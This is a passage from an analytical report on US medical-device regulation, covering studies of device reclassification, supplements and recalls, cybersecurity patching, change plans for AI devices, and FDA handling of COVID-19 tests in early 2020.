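where Y is the outcome, such as patents filed, and D is 1 for a reclassified device after its move and 0 otherwise. The first γ absorbs permanent differences between devices, the second absorbs whatever affected all of them in a given year, ε is the remaining noise, and β is the effect of the move. Rogers builds a separate dataset for each move and then "stacks" them. This prevents a device that the FDA reclassified in 1994 from serving as an untouched comparison for one that it reclassified in 2008.

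He compares the reclassified devices with three groups. The first contains devices that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. The second contains devices for similar ailments, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved. For the third, which he prefers, he matches each reclassified device with two others that had similar records before the move. In all three comparisons, the reclassified devices and the others followed similar trends before the moves.

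This table gives the results from the preferred comparison. Each figure is an annual average for one device type, and an asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Before, Class III | Change after move to II | Before, Class II | Change after move to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62* | 16.46 | +10.35 |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36* | 7.45 | +5.38* |
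| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00* | – | – |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | 0.14 | −1.77* |
| Reported life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | 0.07 | −0.65 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

### From Class III to Class II

Rogers puts the increase in patents and FDA submissions at 140–315%, depending on the measure and comparison group. Submissions from companies new to the device industry rose by 600%, though from a base of less than one every ten years. The companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced.

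If submissions rose from about one a year to four, companies had been holding back roughly three of every four devices they were willing to sell under the lighter rules, which is strong evidence of abandonment. Some of these devices were probably copies of rivals' products or already on sale in Europe. But patents also rose, and other inventors cited the new patents more often, so companies were doing more than clearing a backlog.

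The safety results are less reassuring than Rogers's summary suggests. He describes the rise in serious adverse events as statistically insignificant, which is true of all serious events taken together. But with only 12 types of device, a real increase could easily be statistically insignificant. Hospitalisations rose significantly in the preferred comparison, and in all three comparisons when Rogers used an alternative estimator. In slides for an earlier version, Rogers wrote that these moves "may decrease product safety".

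Reports of hospitalisations could have risen because hospitals used more of the devices, even if each device was no more dangerous. Rogers could not adjust for this because he could link too few Class III devices to insurance claims. His cost-benefit table still includes 1.08 extra deaths a year for each type of device, with a range from a slight fall to 2.4 more. He values these deaths at $10.8 million and the new inventions at about $32 million. On these figures, lighter review has a net benefit, but that result depends on weighing deaths against the value of patents.

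### From Class II to Class I

Removing the application had a smaller effect on innovation. Patents rose by about 62%, which was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison, and the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Prices of procedures that use the devices fell by about 27%. Rogers reports 32%, which is the change in the logarithm of the price. The price estimates are based on few devices and may not be stable. In a ProMarket article about an earlier version of the paper, Rogers also reported that prices fell by roughly 35% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. That result does not appear in the 2025 version.

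Reported harm fell relative to the comparison devices. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations fell by 61–71% and deaths by 40–70%, although the estimate for deaths is less certain. The chance that at least one patent in a given year mentioned safety roughly doubled, from about 5%. Part of that increase may only reflect a rise in the total number of patents, which makes it more likely that at least one mentions safety.

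It would be remarkable if abolishing a safety review made products safer, and the table gives a reason for caution. A device that caused 0.14 hospitalisations a year cannot cause 1.77 fewer, so reports must have risen sharply among the comparison devices and by less among the reclassified ones.

### A database that changed in the same year

Matthew Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, noticed this mismatch in an earlier version of the study and offered an explanation. The FDA's public database of adverse events began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and voluntary reporters in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I also happened in 1996. Two devices that looked equally safe in the sparse earlier records might have looked very different once manufacturers' reports were added, even if the FDA had not changed the class of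 either one. For the same reason, similar trends before 1996 are weak evidence that the trends would have stayed similar without the moves.

Fiedler suggested using only the kinds of report that the database had covered throughout. Rogers's 2025 version comes close to this by separating manufacturers' reports from the rest. Serious events fell in both sets, though the margins of error for manufacturers' reports are wider in later years. The decline also holds for a subset of devices when he divides events by the number of procedures. Recalls, which come from separate records, eventually ran about 50% below those in the comparison group. But the recall records begin in 2000, so we can't tell from them whether the two groups of devices had similar recall rates before the moves, and the gap opened only about seven years after the moves.

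These checks make it less likely that the database explains the whole result, but they don't establish how large the improvement was. Rogers accepts that the wider coverage probably inflated the immediate fall.

Fiedler also objected that the FDA did not choose devices at random. The devices it moved out of Class III had very different profiles from those it left there, and he asked why the FDA had originally put the "matched" Class II devices in a different class. The comparison with devices reclassified later partly addresses this objection, because the FDA eventually judged those suitable for reclassification too. Otherwise, Rogers largely concedes the point in the 2025 version, where he says his estimates apply to the lower-risk devices within each class. For the 1998 batch, the FDA had required that a device have no reported deaths in previous years.

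### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to legal liability. Before 1996, courts often ruled that patients could not sue over a Class II device under state law, because the FDA had cleared it. Class I devices had no such protection. A company whose device moved to Class I no longer had to submit an application, but it lost this legal defence and so had more reason to prevent injuries.

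If this is right, large companies should improve most, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying damages in full. Among publicly traded firms, the largest became over 150% more likely to file a safety-related patent. Smaller firms responded less and had smaller reductions in serious events.

In 2015 the FDA stopped requiring an application for more than 200 types of Class II device. Patients could already sue over most of them. Rogers found no significant change in serious events or recalls. He takes this as evidence that the gains from the earlier moves came from added liability, since removing review alone produced no improvement.

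The database's expansion in 1996 may have created the earlier improvement, which would also explain why there was none in 2015, when the database did not expand in the same way. Timing is also a problem for the liability explanation. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection of Class II devices generally, so companies whose devices stayed in Class II lost much of the same defence that year. This should have narrowed the difference that Rogers is trying to explain.

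The 2015 batch may be more useful evidence on whether review prevents harm. The FDA stopped reviewing many low-risk devices, patients' right to sue stayed much the same, and injuries did not detectably rise. Reviewers seem to have been preventing very few injuries (c·q·B was small in the break-even model), so even a modest burden was hard to justify.

### When a device is old enough

Rogers's second explanation is that engineers already know how a mature device fails, so standards can cover the known faults and a reviewer has less to discover. To test this, he estimated the effect of reclassification on the safety of each device type and compared it with how long that type had existed. He measured safety as the share of adverse-event reports that were serious.

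Moves to lighter review had better results for older device types. The fitted line crosses from harm to benefit at an age of about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. More than 80% of current Class III types are past the 30-year threshold, but only 25% of Class II types are past the 63-year one.

The direction is plausible, but the thresholds are too uncertain to write into a rule. The 30-year figure comes from only 25 types of device, and the relationship behind the 63-year figure is weak. That relationship becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero when Rogers uses the number of serious events instead of their share. A language model also supplied many of the introduction dates, and its dates matched hand-checked ones only moderately well.

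### What testing was worth for stents

Coronary stents are a harder case for lighter review. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart, and companies often bring out new designs. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied the stents on sale in the United States and five European countries from 2004 to 2013. Regulators in both regions checked safety, but the FDA also wanted evidence of effectiveness, usually from large randomised trials. For stents approved in the United States, the trials published before approval had a median total of 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for those approved in Europe. With less testing required, European doctors could choose from 39 stents, compared with 11 in the United States, and they got the stents that later reached the United States an average of ten months earlier.

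Some stents already on sale in Europe were also going through American trials. Use of these stents rose and became steadier as trial results came in, while use of stents that weren't in trials did neither. Grennan and Town conclude that doctors were learning from the trials and learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient got and how the patient fared.

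They then estimated how much testing would be best. In their model, uncertainty about a stent's quality after T months of extra trials is

σ²(T) = 1 / (1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_EU² + T/σ_A²)

Here σ_Q is how much new stents vary in quality, σ_EU is the error in the European tests, and σ_A is the error in one month of extra trials. More testing always reduces uncertainty, but each extra month reduces it by less, while patients wait and costs rise. The total benefit to patients and manufacturers peaked at 16 or 17 months of testing beyond the European requirement. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum.

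The best amount of extra testing depends heavily on σ_Q, which measures how much quality varies among new products. It fell to a month or less when Grennan and Town halved σ_Q, and rose to 18 or 19 months when they doubled it. Doubling σ_Q also roughly doubled the gain from testing. This supports Rogers's argument about maturity, because trials are worth little when new versions of a product are all much alike.

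The study could not test the removal of basic safety checks, because both regions required them. It also left out how testing rules affect what companies choose to invent, where Rogers found the largest effects, so the best testing period for stents may be shorter than 16 months.

### Six million hidden reports

Lawsuits and learning from use both require people to find out about injuries, but for twenty years the FDA kept many injuries out of public view. From 1999 it let some manufacturers file quarterly summaries that never entered the public database. After a journalist exposed this in 2019, the agency ended the practice and released 6 million reports on 102 types of device. The public database had received 9 million reports over the same period. If any of the devices in Rogers's study were among the 102 types, his counts of their injuries are too low.

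*Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Cunningham and Kao, 2025) found that applications for new devices in the affected markets then fell by 19% relative to other markets. Most of the fall came after the release rather than in 2017, when the FDA began winding down the programme. Companies reacted mainly to what they learned about their competitors' products.

Among companies with no earlier approvals in the affected markets, the share of patents that concerned safety rose by about five percentage points, from an average of around 3%. Patents show what companies were trying to invent, but Cunningham and Kao did not test whether injuries fell. Fewer new companies also entered these markets, so patients may have gained better designs from some firms and lost other designs altogether. The drop in applications did not necessarily make patients less safe, since some of the missing devices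 may have shared the faults that the reports revealed.

### How far the results reach

The case for lighter review is good for products like hospital beds, which have been used for decades, have well-understood faults, and come from makers that can pay damages. It is weaker for the devices that left Class III, where innovation rose most but hospitalisations may also have risen. None of the devices in Rogers's main analysis was life-sustaining, and all had been on the market before the FDA relaxed its rules, so his results don't support skipping trials of a new heart implant. The stent study suggests that skipping them would leave doctors unsure which implants work.

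The study also provides little direct evidence about repairs. Rogers counts a device the first time its brand name appears in the FDA's records, so a new version of an infusion pump with a better valve but the same name would not count as an innovation. Companies file changes to approved devices separately, often as supplements to the original approval.

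## Updates to approved medical devices

To change a high-risk (Class III) device such as a pacemaker, a company usually files a supplement, which is an application to amend the original approval. The company must show that the changed version is still safe and effective, but it does not have to prove the whole device again. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, followed 373 devices that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the agency had approved 10,776 supplements of five types for these devices.

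| Type of supplement | Typical use | Share of supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New medical uses and some major design changes | 1.2% |
| 180-day | Major design changes and new labelling | 16.7% |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 11.5% |
| Special | Safer labelling and some manufacturing changes | 3.3% |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing changes | 67.3% |

The first three types need prior approval. A 30-day notice is a form of notify and proceed. A company can put the change in a special supplement into effect while the FDA is still reviewing it, much as a brand-name drug company can add a stronger warning during review.

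The special route is meant for safety improvements, but it is rarely used for changes to the device itself. Only five of the 1,635 design changes that Dubin and colleagues counted went through it. Nearly all the rest were 180-day or real-time supplements, so a safer part generally waits for the same review as a cheaper one, as happens with drugs.

### Fifty changes to one pacemaker

Companies have made many changes despite the queue. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) covers every approval of a pacemaker, implantable defibrillator or similar device from 1979 to 2012. There were 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements for each original. About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design. Each original approval averaged 2.6 supplements a year, not counting manufacturing changes that did not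 affect the design. Cardiac implants have more supplements than most devices, but not vastly more. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) gives totals for all high-risk devices up to the end of 2024 that work out at about 32 supplements each.

These counts make it hard to argue that the FDA prevents companies from changing high-risk devices after approval, but they exclude any changes that companies abandoned.

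Of the 64 supplements for cardiac implants that the FDA approved through the 180-day route from 2010 to 2012, only 15 (23%) included new clinical data. Laboratory tests may be enough for a new battery or a stronger case, and Rome and colleagues, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, warned against concluding that the FDA was failing to review supplements. But the cardiac implants doctors were using in 2012 had often been redesigned several times since a company last tested a version in a full trial.

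### Two defibrillator leads

A defibrillator's lead is the wire that carries its shock to the heart, so a patient whose lead fails may not get a shock when one is needed. The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead through a 180-day supplement and St Jude Medical's Riata lead through a real-time supplement, both as changes to devices it had first approved in the mid-1990s. According to Dubin and colleagues, both leads had high failure rates, and reports linked them to several deaths. The companies recalled Sprint Fidelis in 2007 and Riata in 2011, after doctors had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of people. Going back to an older lead was not realistic for most of these patients, because replacing a lead means another operation.

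The leads are good evidence that easy changes to a device can do harm, but weaker evidence about safety fixes, because both were new models rather than repairs. The FDA also reviewed both leads before approving them and missed the problem. More clinical data might have revealed it, but a lead can take years to wear out, so a trial of a few months could have missed it too.

The HeartMate II heart pump is a closer match to the changes at issue here. In 2010, the FDA approved a redesign of its bend relief, a part that helps prevent kinks in the tube that carries blood out of the pump. In 2012, bend reliefs were coming loose, which led to a Class 1 recall, the most serious type. The FDA's recall database did not link the approval to the recall. Dubin and colleagues could do so only because other researchers had investigated the case.

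Each additional supplement a year was also associated with a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15–44%), after adjusting for panel-track supplements and whether the device was cardiovascular. This association may not be causal. Widely used devices are likely to have more supplements and more recalls, and a fault in the original design could lead to both recalls and a series of repairs, which the maker files as supplements. Half of the recalled devices had their first recall within 1.9 years of the original approval, which leaves little time for later changes to have caused it.

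### Patches that did not need permission

Security patches are a simpler test, because a patch's only purpose may be to make the device safer. The FDA tells manufacturers in its cybersecurity fact sheet that they can always update a device to improve its cybersecurity, and that the agency does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose. The manufacturer still has to check that the patched device works.

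Some manufacturers acted as though the rule were stricter than it was. Aftin Ross, a senior project manager at the FDA, told a panel at the Def Con hacking conference that companies had sometimes cited FDA requirements as a reason for not fixing a vulnerability. According to SC Magazine's report on the panel, the agency issued its 2016 guidance partly to correct such misconceptions. In 2002, Beattie and colleagues had already named FDA rules as a cause of late patching.

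Ross did not say whether these companies had misunderstood the rules or were using them as an excuse. The words "typically" and "solely" leave some room for honest doubt. Suppose the infusion pump company has a patch that closes a security hole and also corrects an error in how the pump displays the dose. Because the patch is not solely for security, somebody has to work out whether it needs review, and a cautious lawyer may advise waiting. The company could release the security fix separately, but would then have to test two updates.

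SC Magazine also reports that vulnerability disclosures rose by at least 400% after the FDA clarified its position. That is consistent with the mistaken belief having held companies back. But the figure counts disclosures rather than patches, and growing general attention to device security in those years may have contributed to the rise.

The hospital and industry speakers on the same panel mostly blamed other things. Tara Larson, who ran product security at the device maker Abbott, said it was hard to write a patch that would not break the device. Some of Abbott's products are inside patients' bodies or in their homes, where a technician cannot easily install an update. Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health Care, a hospital group, said staff would have to visit nearly every machine in person, whereas an office can patch all its computers from one desk. Hospitals often did not know which of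 their devices contained a newly discovered flaw, and manufacturers had no standard way of telling them, so the news might come by email or appear on a vendor's website.

All of these obstacles would remain if the FDA stopped regulating devices. Testing comes closest to being a compliance burden, because the FDA requires it, but a sensible manufacturer would test a patch for a defibrillator anyway.

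One speaker, Erik Decker, head of information security at Intermountain Healthcare, wanted more rules. He had tried to write patching deadlines into contracts with suppliers. Some signed, but others refused and said they would just recall the device. Decker asked why good security practice could not be a requirement.

### The duty to patch

Congress moved some way in that direction at the end of 2022, when it added section 524B to the main US law on drugs and devices. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, a company applying to sell one has had to submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time" after the device goes on sale. It must also make updates and patches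 available, have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a list of the device's software components. If hospitals can see that list, it should help with the problem Jacques described, because they can check it when someone finds a flaw in a common component.

This compliance burden pushes companies towards fixing things, but it could also discourage some repairs to older products. The section does not apply to applications filed before the March 2023 date. However, if the maker of an older cyber device wants to make a change that needs FDA review, the new application has to meet the cybersecurity requirements. A company that wants to replace a faulty sensor in a ten-year-old monitor might therefore have to deal with the monitor's security as well, and might decide to leave the sensor alone. The FDA limits this risk by asking for less information when a change does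 not affect cybersecurity. Whether companies have abandoned repairs for this reason is unknown.

### Approving an AI update before it exists

AI devices can become less accurate even if nobody changes them. A program that reads chest scans may do worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients. Retraining it on recent data can help, but companies generally sell a fixed version, and a significant change usually needs a new application.

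*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 the median time from application to clearance was 151 days for AI devices that used the 510(k) route. The median was 372 days for new types of device, which go through a process called De Novo. Most of these applications were for new products, so an update might be quicker.

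In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA calls this form of pre-agreed change plan a "predetermined change control plan". The company submits it with the application for the device, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts. (The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three.)

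The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining the model on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the company should also say whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version or some will get one adapted to their patients.

The modification protocol describes how the company will make and test each change. It covers where new data will come from, how the company will keep training and test data separate, which parts of the model it will retrain, what scores the new version must reach, and how users will find out about the update. The company must set these scores before it knows how the new version performs.

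In the impact assessment, which comes last, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the device will work less well for some groups of patients. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release any listed change that passes the tests. The plan does not cover a new medical use or a model that keeps learning on its own without limits. In the break-even model, the wait T for later updates shrinks to the time the company's own tests take. The share of harmful updates caught, c, then depends on how good those tests are, since no reviewer looks at the finished update.

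### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The disease is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung conditions, and doctors sometimes have to remove a piece of lung to be sure. The FDA authorised the program in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update made under that plan.

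Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath), and combines its output with the original model's. If any of those details are missing, the program reverts to version 1, so the product has a form of rollback built in.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's thresholds of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program clears. The company, IMVARIA, also had to show with 95% confidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

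| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed, but the improvement was small. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Each version found fewer than 12% of the cases among patients whose breathing was still nearly normal, the group in which an early diagnosis might help most.

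The 10-point margin is generous, so a version slightly worse than the original could have passed. This may be reasonable if the change brings some other benefit, such as working with more scanners, but a doctor might assume that every update is an improvement. The FDA's framework compares new versions with the one it originally authorised, which should prevent small losses from adding up.

Reusing the same 300 patients is a bigger worry. If a company tests version after version on one group, it will gradually learn what scores well on that group, and the test will become less informative about other patients. Reuse does make the comparison fair and cheap, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that none of these patients were in the training data, but they acknowledge that their test was not a new independent validation.

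They also argue that the plan greatly shortened a process that could otherwise have taken years. That may be right, particularly if the alternative was a new clinical study, but they give no dates for the work on version 2. By Almarie and colleagues' figures, the FDA's review of a 510(k) application would typically have accounted for about five months of that time. Some of the authors work for IMVARIA, which has an obvious interest in the plan looking like a success.

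### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Almarie and colleagues found a much higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

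The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 devices with plans came out in 2024, that leaves only 15 of Dabek's 43 for the other two years. Yet *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review covering clearances up to April 2026, lists 22 in radiology alone for 2025. Carvalho and colleagues counted only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024, which fits Dabek's total much better.

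Differences in the records probably explain part of this. Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's published summary of each device, while Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases. The radiology review found that the two kinds of record disagreed for 9 of the 34 AI devices with plans. Dabek's count may also be slightly low. It puts the first plan in the third quarter of 2023, but PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes an FDA category, created that February, for imaging software with such a plan. The different totals also explain part of the gap in percentages, since 794 devices in three years is about 265 a year, well above Almarie's 168.

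The 5.4% figure is therefore approximate, and 16.7% looks too high for the whole period. By either figure, at least five in six AI devices came to market without a plan.

### Why so few

Timing is part of the explanation. The FDA did not issue final guidance on these plans until December 2024, after companies had designed many of the devices in Dabek's sample and submitted their applications. Of the 34 radiology devices with plans, 65% received clearance in 2025, so use may be rising quickly from a low base.

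A plan is also limited to changes that the company foresees when it applies. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee what changes they will need. This is a serious limit for safety fixes, because most of them respond to unexpected problems. A plan can still help when the company can predict the remedy but not the fault. A company may not know which scanner's images its program will misread, but it can get permission in advance to retrain the program on images from new scanners. It can't get advance permission for a fix that requires a new kind of model or a narrower medical use.

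Some companies may not need a plan. The FDA does not require a new 510(k) for every software change, so a company that expects to make only small changes would gain little from the extra work.

Beyond this, the explanations are mostly guesses. Joshua Oyster, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray interviewed in Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* in October 2024, thought many companies were waiting to see how others got on. The FDA encourages companies to discuss a proposed plan with it before they apply, and Oyster wondered whether this would use up the time the plan was supposed to save. Under draft guidance on plans for devices in general, a plan should contain only a "limited number" of changes, but the guidance didn't specify how many, so the number allowed might depend on the reviewer. Oyster advises device companies and his concerns are reasonable, but he raised them before the final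 guidance, and they are not evidence of what companies decided.

Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to run such plans in practice. Dabek and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that the barriers remained "unidentified". Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek's team found companies with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, which counts against the idea that only large firms can cope with the paperwork.

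European companies have had less opportunity to use change plans. Freyer and colleagues say that the cost of having an update reassessed often leads manufacturers there to sell AI devices with models that never change. If so, the burden of compliance is causing companies to abandon updates before proposing them. However, Freyer and colleagues don't say how many manufacturers do this, and one of them works for Philips, which makes such devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to its device rules, and the EU AI Act already has a similar exception.

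In October 2025 the Australian firm Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The company called the existing routes "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The FDA refused in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists reasons including the risk of false results, variation in how well devices perform, and the limits of monitoring them after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also doubted that having one cleared device proved a company could develop another, and that it suggested manufacturers use change plans instead.

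The refusal is consistent with Rogers's results, in which lighter review worked best for decades-old types of device. Change plans also depend on monitoring after sale, because a company has to notice that its program is getting worse before it can retrain it. The radiology review found that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified the drop in accuracy that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain those details, but hospitals using the software cannot check.

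## COVID-19 tests in early 2020

Medical tests are devices too, and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic the FDA made opposite decisions about two kinds of test within six weeks. In February 2020 it required laboratories to get permission before using their own tests, although the only test it had authorised was failing. In March it let companies sell antibody tests without permission, and many of them were unreliable.

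A diagnostic test detects the virus and shows who is infected now. An antibody test detects the immune system's response in the blood and shows who had the virus earlier.

### How the first test failed

On 4 February the US health secretary declared that the emergency justified using unapproved tests. The FDA could then issue an emergency use authorisation, which requires a reasonable belief that a product may work rather than the usual reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. This helped manufacturers. But the FDA had generally not enforced its approval rules on tests that a laboratory designed and ran in-house, so the declaration imposed a new form of prior approval on hospital and state laboratories.

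The first authorisation went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Most of the dates below come from *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The account of events on 6 and 8 February comes from NPR's *CDC Report*, which drew on an unpublished CDC review.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
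|---|---|
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after receiving the full application |
| 6 February | The CDC's final quality check suggests that a third of its kits could fail |
| 8 February | Laboratories trying out the kits find that something is wrong |
| 10 February | The CDC tells the FDA that ten laboratories have trouble with one component, N3 |
| 15 February | The CDC reports trouble with a second component, N1, and starts considering how laboratories could use the kits they have |
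| 21 February | The CDC tells the FDA that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| 24 February | The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some of them use their own tests |
| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories run the CDC's test without N3 |
| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests and apply for authorisation afterwards |
| 16 March | The FDA lets companies sell antibody tests without authorisation |
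| 4 May | The FDA again requires commercial makers of antibody tests to apply |

A later study by the CDC's own scientists, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), found that synthetic viral material had contaminated N1 during the CDC's quality checks. It also found a design flaw in N3, which had two ingredients that could stick to each other and produce a positive signal when there was no virus. In the kits the CDC sent out, N3 gave a false signal in 97% of blank samples, compared with 0.5–2% for the batch the CDC had used to validate the test. An FDA official who visited the laboratories in February had concluded that the design was sound and that contamination was to blame.

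Haste contributed to the failure of the CDC's first COVID-19 test kit. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the laboratory in charge normally had two or three scientists. Its leader asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. A second CDC laboratory made the kit's ingredients and the synthetic viral material in the same space, which it usually avoided because of the risk of contamination. The CDC shipped kits before it had finished checking them.

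Prior approval didn't catch these problems. A one-day review of the CDC's data could hardly have found a flaw that showed up in at most one blank sample in 50. *Invited commentary*, an article on the American response to the pandemic, notes that the authorisation also waived the FDA's normal manufacturing standards for the CDC.

### Counting the lost days

The CDC's mistakes and the permission rule held up testing at the same time, so it is easy to blame either one for the whole delay.

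If the kits had worked, public health laboratories could have started testing around 8 February. Those whose only problem was N3 had to wait until 26 February, 18 days later. The news took two days to reach the FDA, and the CDC took another five to start looking for a way to use the existing kits. The CDC spent the last 11 days collecting evidence that the test worked without N3 and getting the FDA's agreement, because dropping a component was a change to an authorised product. The Inspector General's account doesn't show how those 11 days were divided between the CDC's work and the FDA's. Laboratories with a faulty N1 waited longer.

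The permission rule kept other laboratories from using their own tests for 25 days, from 4 to 29 February. The CDC's kits were also failing for 18 of those days, so the rule was the only one of these two obstacles in place for about a week. But the rule also made the kit failure much more damaging, because no other laboratory had an authorised test to use instead.

The rule can have delayed any laboratory by at most 25 days, and it delayed most by less because they had no test ready. Developers had trouble getting virus samples to check their tests against, and a careful laboratory would have needed those samples under any rule. In the week after the FDA relaxed the rule, seven laboratories said they were starting to test. The number reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

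A laboratory's emergency application ran to about 40 pages, compared with about 1,000 for full approval, according to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020) by Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials in charge of devices and diagnostic tests. Even so, some laboratories told the agency that they might not develop a test because proving its accuracy was too burdensome. Others didn't know they could apply. This is unusually good evidence of abandonment because it comes from officials who had reason to play it down.

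There is also a little evidence that compliance work diverted developers from testing patients. By the end of May the FDA had revised one of its application templates six times, and some developers had to repeat experiments to meet a new version. One told the HHS Office of Inspector General that repeating the work had disrupted patient testing.

In Europe, 38 laboratories in 24 countries could test by 29 January, but contaminated commercial ingredients then delayed testing in several countries, according to *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination*. The CDC's mistake was therefore not unique, and a country is safer if it doesn't depend on a single test.

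### Testing on the honour system

The FDA's new policy of 29 February was a form of notify and proceed. A qualified laboratory had to check its own test, tell the FDA, and submit a full application within 15 business days. Shuren and Stenzel called this putting laboratories "on the honor system".

Of the first seven laboratories to use the policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had design or validation problems. The FDA later analysed 125 applications from laboratories and found such problems in 82 of them, or 66%. That figure combines tests that gave wrong answers with tests whose makers hadn't properly shown that they gave right ones, so it isn't the share of tests that were inaccurate. In most cases the FDA helped the laboratory correct the problem and testing continued. But patients could be getting results from a test for weeks or months before the agency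 reviewed it.

On 16 March the FDA made a similar offer to companies that made diagnostic tests, but few accepted, and most waited for authorisation before selling anything. The Inspector General couldn't establish why, but one developer that went ahead found that insurers wouldn't pay for its unauthorised test. Authorisation also gave companies some protection from lawsuits. Dropping a requirement can have little effect if a company's customers still insist on it.

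### The antibody tests

Under another policy of 16 March, a company could sell an antibody test without ever applying for authorisation if it had checked the test itself, notified the FDA and told users about the test's limits. The FDA wanted to keep its reviewers for diagnostic tests, and it regarded antibody tests mainly as a research tool. It restricted the policy to laboratories certified for complex work, reasoning that their staff could tell a good test from a bad one.

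Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws* reports that 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA within two weeks, and 164 had by the end of April. By early May the agency had reviewed only 12 of the tests on sale. Some tests performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose a current infection or had FDA approval.

On 4 May the FDA partly reversed course, as Shah and Shuren announced in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. Commercial manufacturers had to apply within ten business days or stop distributing their tests. They could keep selling while the FDA considered their applications, and O'Reilly notes in *What you should know on FDA's new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules* that tests a laboratory had developed for itself remained exempt.

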